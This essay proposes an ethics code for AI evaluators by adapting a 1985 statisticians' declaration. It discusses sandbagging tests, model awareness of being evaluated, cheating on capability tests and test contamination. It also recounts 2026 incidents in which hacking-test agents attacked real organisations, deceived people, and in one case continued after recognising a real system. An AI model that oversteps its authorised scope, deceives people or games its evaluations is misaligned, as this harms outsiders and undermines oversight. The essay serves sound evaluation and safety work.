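METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Saying so was a good example of the candour that clause 3.1 calls for, because METR could have reported only the 11.3 hours and cited its standard method. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, and it told readers that it based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied.

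The committee's "counsel of caution" is ambiguous in AI evaluation. A cautious survey statistician claims less, but a low estimate of a model's ability can make a dangerous model look safe. A model that cheated on a long task might have been able to solve it honestly, in which case the estimate of 11.3 hours is too low. Evaluators should say whether overestimating or underestimating the model's ability would be more dangerous, and report both the high and low estimates.

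Sometimes an honest evaluator has to report that the test was too easy. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, and reported that it could not set one without more hard tasks. METR also warns that its time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

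### A model that recognised the test

Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 raises a different problem of accuracy. Apollo tested whether the model would "sandbag", meaning deliberately do badly to avoid some consequence. It gave GPT-5.5 evidence that a high score might lead its developer to block its release or make it unlearn abilities, which created an incentive to score below 50 per cent. GPT-5.5 still got 99.6 per cent right.

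But the model's written reasoning often contained signs that it thought someone was testing its alignment. According to Apollo's figures in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, these signs were moderate or stronger in 52 per cent of the samples with an incentive to underperform, and in 0 per cent of the comparison samples without one. The reasoning sometimes called the exercise a "sandbagging/deception eval".

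This leaves two explanations for the good result. GPT-5.5 may have had no inclination to sandbag, or it may have recognised that it was being tested and given the answers the testers wanted. The 0 per cent figure suggests that the incentive itself revealed the test.

The other 48 per cent of the samples are somewhat reassuring, because the model would have got about 99 per cent of them right even if every wrong answer fell among them. But Apollo could count only the suspicions that the model wrote down. In separate training experiments, OpenAI found that a model's reasoning about its situation could become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment evaluation.

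An honest report therefore has to give the reassuring score and the 52 per cent together, as OpenAI's did. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, leaves out the 52 per cent and states that Apollo found no evidence of substantially higher risk from scheming than in its comparison models. This summary is accurate, but many people will read nothing else, so clause 3.1 should apply to summaries too.

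Apollo, quoted by Forkast, warned that the lower rate for GPT-5.6 Sol "is not an unambiguous improvement on its own", because the model might merely show its awareness less.

Evaluators should also report how awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic said little or nothing about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to adjust their confidence in the other results.

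An evaluator may also decline to give a verdict, as Apollo did for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Ivanov, citing Anthropic's report on the model, gives the model's strong evaluation awareness as one reason. Apollo had received its first version of the model on 24 January, twelve days before the release. Few professional codes mention the option of giving no verdict, but a code for AI evaluators should protect it, because a developer with a release date will usually prefer a weak conclusion to none.

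### What an honest report must say

A code for AI evaluators can be more specific about reliability than the Declaration. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian industry department that houses the country's AI Safety Institute, complements OpenAI's guidance. Taken together, they would have a report state:

- what claim the test supports, for example that a model can do something, that it outperforms another model or that its safeguards hold;
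- which version of the model the evaluators tested, and with what harness, tools, safeguards and budget;
- how they checked for reward hacking, refusals, leaked questions, broken tasks and signs that the model recognised the test, and how much the result changes when they exclude the affected runs;
- how uncertain the result is;
- what ties the evaluators have to the developer.

OpenAI's list of what a report should contain omits the last item, which is notable for a company that outside evaluators test. The list also leaves open how third parties should evaluate misalignment, although much of Apollo's work aims to do this.

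ISED illustrates uncertainty with the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. But such an interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. It would not have revealed that half of GPT-5.4's apparent time horizon depended on how METR classified shortcuts.

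Evaluators need the same candour about their checks. Every model in the AI Security Institute's study of cheating tried to cheat on some of the institute's hacking tests, and asking the models afterwards did not reliably reveal it. Staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and the institute says that "to the best of our knowledge" no model has cheated undetected in those results. The qualifier is right, because the institute cannot know how much cheating its staff missed.

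### Publishing a method without spoiling the test

Clause 2.4 says that statisticians should not keep the methods behind published data confidential. A survey office can publish its questionnaire because households do not study it to get a better score. Developers, however, train models on huge amounts of public text, and if that text includes a test's questions and answers, a later model may have memorized them. Evaluators call this contamination, and it means the score no longer shows how the model would do on new problems.

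ISED recommends that evaluators never release all of a test's questions. The questions they hold back serve as a control, because a model that does much better on the published questions than on the secret ones has probably seen the published ones before. Evaluators would have to hold back a large share, since a developer can use the published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training. Evaluators can also mark a published test with a "canary string", distinctive text that helps detect whether the test has got into training data, but the string does not keep the test out.

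Even a description of the questions can help a developer raise a score. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's tasks come from HCAST, a collection with a published description of each task. The post advises anyone who wants a longer time horizon to train on cybersecurity contests, which made up most of the few tasks between two and four hours long. A model trained this way would get better at the contests, but its time horizon would be a worse guide to its other abilities.

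Running a test can also expose its questions, because whoever hosts the model receives them all. When METR tests an open-source model through a hosting company, it chooses a company that will not keep any data from its private tasks.

A code has to specify from whom evaluators must keep the test questions secret. Usually it is most important to keep them from the developer whose model is being tested. FrontierMath kept its problems from the public, but OpenAI, whose model took the test, had most of them.

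A revised clause 2.4 could treat the method and the questions separately. Evaluators would publish how they built, checked and scored the test, along with a few examples, but keep enough questions secret for a fair retest. ISED suggests a similar division for questions about weapons or hacking, which could harm people outside the test if published.

If evaluators could withhold test questions by citing contamination, they could hide a badly made test. For details too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the report's writers give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the report. The same remedy would work for secret questions.

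### Review by colleagues who cannot see the model

Under clause 3.2, statisticians should give colleagues enough information to assess their methods and findings. METR does this well for its time-horizon measurements of public models by publishing the data and analysis code, so anyone can redo the calculation. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected the measurements and recorded the correction on the same page as the results.

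METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol is much harder to repeat. OpenAI gave METR access that ordinary customers don't get, including the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR also used OpenAI's private answers to questions about risk. A colleague could rerun some of the tasks on the public model but could not check all the evidence behind the conclusions.

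Anthropic says it cannot publish all the information relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. Instead it gives a few evaluators deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". This is better than relying on the company's word, but other evaluators still cannot find mistakes in evidence they have not seen.

ISED distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. A revised clause 3.2 could build on this by requiring a second reviewer, either another evaluator with the same access or a government institute, to examine the full evidence and say publicly whether they agree. McCaslin and colleagues already propose that reports describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean. The second reviewer would need the developer's permission to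 see the evidence, so this clause, unlike the one on accuracy, cannot work if only evaluators adopt it.

Clause 3.2 also directs criticism at methods rather than the people who chose them, which is fair only when critics can see the methods.

### Who is the subject?

The Declaration's section on subjects covers "individuals, households and corporate entities". OpenAI is a corporate entity, and when METR evaluates an OpenAI model, it is partly studying OpenAI. Read literally, clause 4.5 would oblige METR to keep OpenAI's identity and records confidential even if nobody had promised confidentiality. Clause 4.6 would require METR to take steps to stop readers from working out which company it had studied. Clause 4.4 would require it to protect OpenAI, as far as possible, from the harmful effects of taking part, which could include reputational damage from a bad result.

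These rules make sense for companies in a business survey. A factory that reports its sales to a statistics office could lose customers if a competitor saw the figures, and the statistician wants only the total for the industry. The committee explained that statistical data are used to answer questions such as "how many?", not "who?". But readers of an AI evaluation want to know whether a particular company's model is dangerous. The evaluator is more like a restaurant inspector, who is expected to name the restaurant.

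A code for evaluators should therefore say that the developer under test is not a subject. The developer would still have a claim to secrecy about its training methods and security, much like the claim clause 2.4 gives funders and employers. But this claim would protect only particular information, not the company's identity or an unwelcome conclusion.

AI evaluations involve human subjects, and most of section 4 fits them well. Some volunteer for "uplift" studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task compared with, say, an internet search. METR's time horizons depend on the professionals it pays to attempt the same tasks as the models. These people should know what they are agreeing to and be able to stop.

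Users can be subjects of an evaluation without knowing it. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards partly on records of real use, with identifying details removed. Under clause 4.3, a statistician who gets permission from the custodian of such records must still consider the interests of the people in them. An outside evaluator who receives users' conversations from a developer should do the same.

Employees whom embedded evaluators interview need the most protection. The committee warned statisticians not to rely on "gatekeepers", who control access to subjects, to protect those subjects. A developer is a gatekeeper to its own staff. Its permission for an interview does not count as the employee's consent, and the evaluator should promise confidentiality to the employee directly. In a small team, keeping that promise may require leaving out more than the employee's name.

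### Consent and deception

The other possible subject is the model. Clause 4.2, on informed consent, applies to human subjects, and extending it to models would defeat many tests. An evaluator who announced a test's purpose would risk making the model underperform or behave more cooperatively than usual. O'Brien describes both responses in *Evaluation Awareness*.

The committee came close to ruling out the deliberate deception of people, but AI evaluators routinely deceive the models they test. Apollo's sandbagging test would show little if the model knew that its score had no real consequences. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires methods that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. A model that recognises a test can more easily deceive its evaluators, so they have good reason to disguise the test.

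The committee objected to deception mainly because it shows disrespect for the subject and teaches people to distrust researchers. The first objection matters here only if a model can be wronged. The second has a parallel in AI, because published accounts of disguised tests may end up in training data and help later models recognise the next disguise. That is a practical reason to keep some test designs private, but it does not make the deception itself wrong.

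A workable rule would let evaluators deceive the model but not the report's readers. They would have to disclose that they had disguised the test, how often the model seemed to detect it and, where they could measure it, how detection affected the results. They would still need a strong justification for deceiving a person, as when a red-teamer tricks an employee into revealing a password.

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo, with colleagues, argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or otherwise matter morally in the near future. If they are right, a test that threatens a model with deletion might harm it. Others, including the neuroscientist Anil Seth, think consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case a model could write about fear without feeling any. Nobody can currently settle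 this question. The Declaration leaves animal experiments to separate guidelines, and such guidelines typically require researchers to avoid needless suffering, although animals cannot consent. As a compromise, a code for evaluators could likewise discourage pointlessly cruel tests without requiring a model's consent.

### The clauses compared

| Clause of 1985 | Fit | Version for AI evaluators |
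|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Consider harm from publication | Needs change | Add a procedure for dangerous findings |
| 1.2, 2.1 Agree control and roles in advance | Almost unchanged | Put publication rights, model version and scoring rules in writing |
| 1.3 No misleading methods | Almost unchanged | State budget, safeguards, refusals and whether performance levelled off |
| 2.2 Assess alternatives impartially | Almost unchanged | Explain the choice of harness |
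| 2.3 No terms that depend on the outcome | Almost unchanged | Same rule |
| 2.4 Keep published methods open | Needs change | Publish the method, hold back questions and let an independent body check them |
| 3.1 Do not exaggerate accuracy | Almost unchanged | Report cheating, evaluation awareness and rival estimates, in summaries too |
| 3.2 Let colleagues assess methods | Needs change | Give a second reviewer the same access |
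| 4.2 Informed consent | Fails for models | Keep for volunteers and employees |
| 4.3 Avoid deception | Fails for models | Allow disguised tests and disclose them |
| 4.4 Protect subjects from harm | Fails for developers | Keep for people who take part |
| 4.5, 4.6 Keep subjects' identities confidential | Fails for developers | Name the developer; protect employees, users and volunteers |

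## What do AI testers owe to people outside the test?

The Declaration asks statisticians to consider who might suffer from published findings and to protect the people they study. Someone whom a test hits by accident belongs to neither group, and statisticians in 1985 had little reason to fear that a survey would attack a stranger. The Declaration also leaves obedience to the law to general norms. AI evaluators test systems that can act on the internet by themselves, and in 2026 several of those tests reached people who did not know a test was under way. A code for evaluators therefore has to cover containment, dangerous findings and permission, which the Declaration barely addresses.

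### The AI Security Institute's runaway test

On 25 July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a routine hacking evaluation in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent deceived real people while trying to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance.

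AISI had authorised the agents to attack only the simulated networks. Its instructions listed the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope (OpenAI, 2026). But AISI had also given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It did not tell the agents what they must not do online, because this had seemed unnecessary for models that had been through safety training. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond its scope to solve the task.

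AISI concedes that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". This is awkward for a code built on deliberation, because AISI did weigh the risk, probably sensibly at the time, but nothing obliged anyone to weigh it again when the models improved.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and within about an hour staff had stopped the evaluation and isolated the machines. Later that day AISI disabled all users' access to the models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. But by then the unsanctioned activity had gone on for up to three days, because AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

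Before publishing anything, AISI told GitHub, the software platform where much of this had happened. The two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had dealt with. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account and a 35-page technical report on 4 August. One week from detection to publication is fast for a government body, and AISI did not hide its own mistakes. It took six days to tell OpenAI, perhaps because it first had to work through all the runs. The people the agents had tried to deceive had a better claim to an early warning than OpenAI did, and AISI's public summary does not give the dates when they were notified.

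AISI also said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, but none seems to have appeared by early December. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations, not AISI's, had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller update.

Two other studies of why Mythos 5 had gone beyond its limits came out on 23 October, one by AISI (2026) and one by Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic describes AISI's study as independent. It is independent of Anthropic, but AISI designed and ran the test that went wrong. An outside reviewer would be better placed to judge whether AISI should have allowed internet access. In August AISI and METR were still settling what the review would cover, so the delay may have an innocent explanation, but AISI could still say publicly whether it is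 going ahead.

### A real website with a fictional company's name

AISI had chosen to open its test to the internet, but the second incident began with a mistake. Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers before release, runs hacking exercises in simulated companies. The models were told that they had no internet access when in fact they did. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one exercise, the invented target happened to share its name with a real website. Some models that had trouble reaching the simulated target found the real one, took it for part of the exercise and broke in. They obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

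OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs. Through this search, it had identified three incidents by 24 July, the earliest from April, each affecting a different organisation. It notified Irregular and the organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached had not noticed the incidents. Publishing before it had reached the third could have been risky, but Anthropic named none of the organisations and so gave attackers little information they could use.

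Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that a far larger search found a fourth incident, again in a test built by Irregular. The incident happened in January, but the first search missed it and Anthropic did not discover it until August.

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had also broken into a real website, and OpenAI disclosed this on 4 August. Irregular held back its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, until all the customers concerned had commented, out of respect for their disclosure processes. The delay probably did outsiders little harm, since the affected parties had been warned and the main facts were public. But it also meant that the evaluator described its own test only after the companies that hire it had commented.

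Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts do not quite match. Irregular attributes the problem to a single evaluation scenario and regards the later disclosures as "not materially separate incidents", while Anthropic describes three different scenarios and three affected organisations. Irregular may mean that one underlying fault explains all the incidents, which is plausible, but a company whose systems a model had entered would reasonably count its own case separately.

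Irregular explains more persuasively why nobody noticed. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Logs from a hacking test are full of attacks that the tester wanted, so one unwanted attack is hard to spot. Irregular also says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete its tests. A tester in that position cannot rely on reading the logs afterwards.

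The evaluator also cannot rely on the model to stop. In all four runs that reached the first organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In another incident, a newer research model broke into a real company's application and stopped only when it worked out that the target had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic initially thought these cases were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but a month later it gave both explanations. Under either explanation, the evaluator has to plan for the possibility that the model will behave badly, because a test exists partly to find out whether it does.

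### Containment as a checklist

On 31 August Anthropic set out what it now asks of every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking. Under the practices in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), these testers should:

- run the test in an isolated environment, by default with no internet access, and verify the isolation before each evaluation begins;
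- confirm that the challenge is solvable in principle;
- state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope;
- monitor the run live, and end it if the model leaves that scope.

Each item responds to something that went wrong that summer. Anthropic also asks testers to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the machine, whereas a description becomes false and may lead the model to conclude that whatever it finds must be simulated.

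A simple rule that every invented target must have a domain ending such as ".test" or ".example" could also have prevented the confusion over names. The internet's standards body has long reserved these endings, so no real company can register a matching domain and be hit by accident. But a capable model might recognise the ending and conclude that it was in a test. Irregular instead proposes to recheck its invented names before each run, because people register new domains all the time.

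Realism is also the main objection to isolation. Real attackers use the internet, so a sealed test may understate what a model could do for them. AISI and Irregular both defend some internet access for this reason. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and built tighter network controls and live monitoring. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluation work. Staff must now justify internet access, which used to be the default.

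Anthropic allows exceptions too, but wants to work out with the evaluator whether they could reliably detect and stop a run that went outside its scope. A developer is entitled to care whether its unreleased model attacks strangers, but this arrangement gives the company under test a say in how demanding the test can be. A second evaluator or a government institute could make the same decision without that conflict of interest.

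### Openness about dangerous findings

Sometimes a well-contained test produces a dangerous result, such as a reliable way round a model's safeguards. ISED, the Canadian industry department, starts from the position that evaluators should be as open as they can. Readers and colleagues still need details to judge the result. Openness also matters more when a result is dangerous, because users cannot protect themselves from a weakness they don't know about, and a company that expects the weakness to stay secret has less reason to spend money fixing it.

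The argument for withholding these details is that they also help attackers. ISED warns that a complete public account of a successful attack on a model's safeguards would amount to "a step-by-step adversarial playbook". A test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain the correct answers, and evaluators who published them would then give readers better instructions than the model could. ISED therefore recommends sending the details of an attack securely to parties with an established role in fixing it, such as the developer or a government institute. The public would get a general description from which nobody could infer the technique.

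Such a description is hard to write, because if it is too vague, sceptics will have no reason to believe the result, and if it is too precise, a skilled attacker will know where to look. Withholding a technique also achieves little when it is already circulating online. ISED asks evaluators to make "deliberate and thoughtful decisions" about what to hold back and to analyse carefully what a reader could infer. This is close to the Declaration's approach and is probably right for deciding what to withhold, since no list could anticipate every technique. But it leaves open whom the evaluator should tell and when.

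### Telling the party who can fix it

People who look for flaws in ordinary software use a procedure called coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells whoever can fix the flaw, waits for an agreed or customary period, and then publishes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The wait gives users a chance to get a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. The deadline prevents a company from keeping the finder quiet indefinitely, so a promise of secrecy without one is not coordinated disclosure.

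AISI followed much the same order after its incident, because GitHub had to remove what the agents had left behind before anyone made its location public. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations whose systems its models had entered, but said it would release one with light redactions.

It can be hard to identify who could fix a flaw in an AI model. Andy Zou, Zifan Wang, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson found in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that attacks they had developed on openly available models also worked on commercial ones, including ChatGPT and Claude. They told the companies before publishing. The companies could change their products, but nobody could recall the open models that people had already downloaded, so delaying publication longer would not have fixed those copies.

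It can also be unclear when a developer has fixed a flaw. A company can block one wording of an attack within hours and leave the underlying weakness in place for a year. Publishing after the first repair would therefore be too early, but a complete repair might never come. A workable compromise is for the evaluator to set a publication deadline, repeat the attack with some variations shortly before it, and report whether the attack still works, leaving out the details if it does.

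Some dangerous findings concern a model's capabilities rather than a flaw that the developer can fix. If an evaluator discovers that a model is unusually good at planning a biological attack, the developer can hold back the model or strengthen its safeguards, and a government can prepare. Neither can change the fact that such a model is possible, and competitors may be months from building another. The evaluator can still follow the procedure's order of notification, telling the developer and the relevant authorities first and the public later. How long the public waits should then depend on how long the developer and authorities need to prepare.

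### Permission and the law

Red-teamers use criminals' methods for good purposes, and the law often distinguishes the two groups by whether they had permission. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and the owner can also sue. Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 contains a similar offence and was written without a defence for research in the public interest. In December 2025 the UK's security minister said the government wanted to create one.

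A tester's legal risk depends on what they do. Someone who types awkward questions into a chatbot from their own account is unlikely to be prosecuted for hacking, but they may break the company's terms of use and lose the account, as Reid Southen did at Midjourney. Someone who enters another organisation's server takes a much greater risk. Criminal law is hardest to apply when an AI agent breaks in without its operator meaning it to, because the main offences require a person to have intended the access or known that it was unauthorised. The victims of such an accident might have a better chance with a negligence claim.

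In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it is unclear how far "security" covers work such as testing whether a model gives racist advice.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor, Kevin Klyman and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who tested their models in good faith and followed the company's disclosure rules, and not to suspend those researchers' accounts for the testing. Such protection is called a safe harbour, and it can also be created by law. They argued that developers' terms discouraged useful research, and that the existing programmes for researchers let companies choose their own critics.

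A criminal caught attacking a model could claim to be a researcher. To address this, the proposal would judge people by whether they had followed the disclosure rules, and let independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers in advance. It also objected to companies keeping the sole right to decide who had acted in good faith, an arrangement that gives little reassurance to someone with bad news about the company.

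Adoption since then has been patchy. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI researchers from the law against breaking digital locks, largely because it thought their difficulties came from companies' terms and account bans rather than from that law. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators for their testing or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or threaten anyone with their findings. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases.

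The promise seems to apply only to evaluators a developer has approved for access, so a member of the public who tests a product uninvited may get nothing from it. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws, filled part of this gap in January 2026 with a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in late 2025 to protect good-faith security researchers who meet certain conditions. A statute like this can bind everyone in the country, not just companies that choose to adopt a safe harbour.

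That limit matters a great deal when agents can act on outside services. OpenAI and Anthropic let AISI test their models with the filters off, but neither could permit it to use GitHub in ways that GitHub forbids. GitHub later confirmed that some of the agents' actions had violated its terms.

Security testers usually settle such questions in a document called the rules of engagement. According to a 2008 guide from the US standards agency NIST, it should include the authorised targets, the permitted methods, the people to call if something goes wrong and the signatures of those responsible. tairc, a small research group, argues in *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* that AI testers need their own version. It should specify whether testers may create accounts, use outside tools or touch live services, who can halt the test, and whether a tester who confirms a serious flaw may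 keep exploring or must stop and wait. tairc answers the objection that such rules would make tests predictable by proposing that they fix the target and the boundary, and leave testers free to improvise within those limits.

### An imagined break-in

Suppose a security start-up and a developer share no such document, and the start-up sends AI agents into the developer's business systems through a supplier's software. The agents reach salary records and some customers' contact details, and the start-up announces the result.

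Both sides could then appeal to professional standards. The developer might say that the start-up had broken the rules of the developer's bug bounty, a standing offer to reward outsiders who report flaws under set conditions. The start-up might say that it had followed research standards. Both could be sincere. The developer can point to written rules, but it wrote them itself and is the target of the test. Research standards come from the testers' own side and are looser, so testers can more easily claim to have met them.

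The developer has the better argument on permission, in principle. A company that offers a bounty permits testing on certain conditions, and someone who ignores them loses that permission. The start-up's position is even harder to defend because the supplier's software was involved, and the developer could not authorise an attack on a supplier's systems. Whether the start-up needed the supplier's consent, and had it, therefore matters as much as the developer's rules.

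The start-up has a much stronger case for looking for a way in and reporting it than for opening salary records. Customers whose details are within reach have an interest in learning of the weakness, and a criminal would not respect the bounty's conditions. A company can also draw those conditions so narrowly that nobody may test the weakest part of its defences. But a tester can usually prove access with a harmless sample, without opening salary records. The people named in those records are not part of the dispute, and neither company has asked their permission.

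Both companies would also have reasons to shade their accounts. A security start-up gains if the break-in sounds dramatic, and a developer that holds its customers' data gains if it sounds minor. A neutral person would want to check the bounty's terms, the logs, when the start-up first told the developer, and what happened to any copied data. Those are ordinary factual questions, but if nobody is appointed under the code to answer them, each company would be left to judge itself.

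### Which duties could be fixed rules?

A requirement to get permission is the best candidate for an enforceable rule. A code could forbid testers to enter systems or access private data without written authorisation from whoever controls them, including suppliers. A panel can check whether written authorisation exists far more easily than whether somebody acted in good faith. But the rule must stay narrow. If testers also needed permission to test a public product through their own accounts, developers could veto any test they disliked, and Southen's work on Midjourney would count as misconduct.

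A code can also set definite rules for most of containment by requiring isolation by default, a stated scope, live monitoring and a named person who can stop the run. It can set a time limit for the duty to warn, too. European data protection law already gives an organisation 72 hours, where feasible, to report a personal data breach to the regulator. A similar limit for telling outsiders affected by a test would be demanding but realistic, given that Anthropic took about three days over a weekend. For dangerous findings, a code could set the order of notification and require a deadline for publication.

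A code could not specify how much detail to publish, or how long the deadline should be when no repair is possible. Evaluators also have to judge whether a more realistic test is worth the added danger to people outside it. Britain's Statistics Commission proposed that anyone who wanted an exemption should first make the case in writing to someone else. An evaluator who wanted to open a test to the internet could do the same. The approval could lapse with each new model, so that somebody would have to repeat the judgement that AISI left too long without review.

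## Do codes of conduct change what professionals do?

A rule that evaluators must isolate dangerous tests protects outsiders only if evaluators follow it. Nobody has yet measured whether a code changes how AI evaluators behave, so the best evidence comes from programmers, company employees, environmental auditors and accountants. Giving them a code to read has had little measurable effect, and less than changing who pays them and who checks their work.

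### Showing programmers a code

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society for people who work in computing. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional programmers to imagine having just joined a company in a senior role. They told about half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards, and the rest that it was based on the ACM's code. The second group also saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

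Everyone then worked through 11 dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions that programmers had posted online. For each dilemma, participants could choose between two actions or say they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers on any dilemma.

One dilemma resembled Volkswagen's diesel scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Twenty-one of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not.

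The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than it looks. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the researchers measured what a code adds to a general reminder. The samples were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. On one question about intellectual property, 71 per cent of the professionals with the code chose the same answer, against 50 per cent of those without it, but even this gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 11 dilemmas. Participants also said only what they would do, with no boss, deadline or salary involved.

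None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have written the cheating software, while some of the others would. The researchers did not choose at random who knew about the scandal, so those students may have been more interested in ethics to begin with. Still, the result gives some support to the idea that teaching through real cases, as the Declaration's original commentaries did, might work better.

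A specific promise may also change behaviour more than a set of principles does. In an experiment that Janis Zickfeld and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024, more than 21,000 people played a game in which they could keep more money by evading a tax. Most of them first took one of 21 honesty oaths. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other 11 had no clear effect. An evaluator could similarly sign a precise statement with each report, for example that nobody had removed an unfavourable result. However, the experiment did not test whether oaths work on people whose employers want them to cheat.

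### Studies of business codes

Many more researchers have studied the codes that companies write for their own staff. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) covers 79 studies. Of these, 35 per cent concluded that codes work, 16 per cent found a weak benefit, 33 per cent found no significant effect and 14 per cent had mixed results. One study suggested that codes can do harm.

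These percentages don't measure how likely a code is to work, because the studies measured different things and the count gives good and bad studies equal weight. About 61 per cent of the studies relied on people's impressions. Questionnaires generally gave more favourable results than other methods, especially when managers were judging their own company's code. Only four studies used more or less objective records of conduct.

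One of those four, by Marilynn Mathews, compared 485 American manufacturers and found that having a code made only a slight and statistically insignificant difference to how often federal agencies took civil action against them. But Kaptein and Schwartz point out that a company in legal trouble has an extra reason to adopt a code, which could hide a real benefit. A more encouraging study found that damage to company vehicles at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport fell by 25 per cent in the six months after the airport introduced a code. A before-and-after comparison at one airport can't rule out other causes. Kaptein, who co-wrote that study, also worked as a consultant helping companies develop codes.

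The most relevant experiment for evaluators dates from 1982. Robert Ford and colleagues described a boss who had wrongly calculated that a project would make a large profit and wanted a subordinate to sign the false figures and destroy the correct ones. They told one group of participants that the company's code promised amnesty to anyone who reported the truth to the boss's superior, and another group that the code did not cover the situation. The groups' decisions differed by only 3 per cent. Kaptein and Schwartz object that the experiment shows only that the boss had more influence than the code. That is a fair defence of codes in general, but evaluators most need a code when someone powerful wants a different result.

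Codes seem to work better when other measures support them. Kaptein and Schwartz describe an experiment with students which suggested that codes work only if they come with sanctions. A later study, *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011), found that having a code explained very little of the variation in the unethical behaviour that people observed at work. A fuller model, which included the code's content, how well the company communicated it and whether managers supported it, explained 32 per cent of the variation.

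Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño reached a similar conclusion in a 2010 meta-analysis, which is better than a count because it combines the numerical results of many studies. After allowing for other features of the workplace, they found no detectable effect from merely having a code, but a substantial one from enforcing it. However, according to *The Ethics of Codes of Ethics*, a thesis from the Australian National University, many of the original studies are of low quality and there are few meta-analyses.

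None of this work tests the main uses that Jowell and the ISI had in mind, such as negotiating a contract or defending a colleague under attack. But there is little evidence that reading a code changes conduct.

### Who pays the auditor? An experiment in Gujarat

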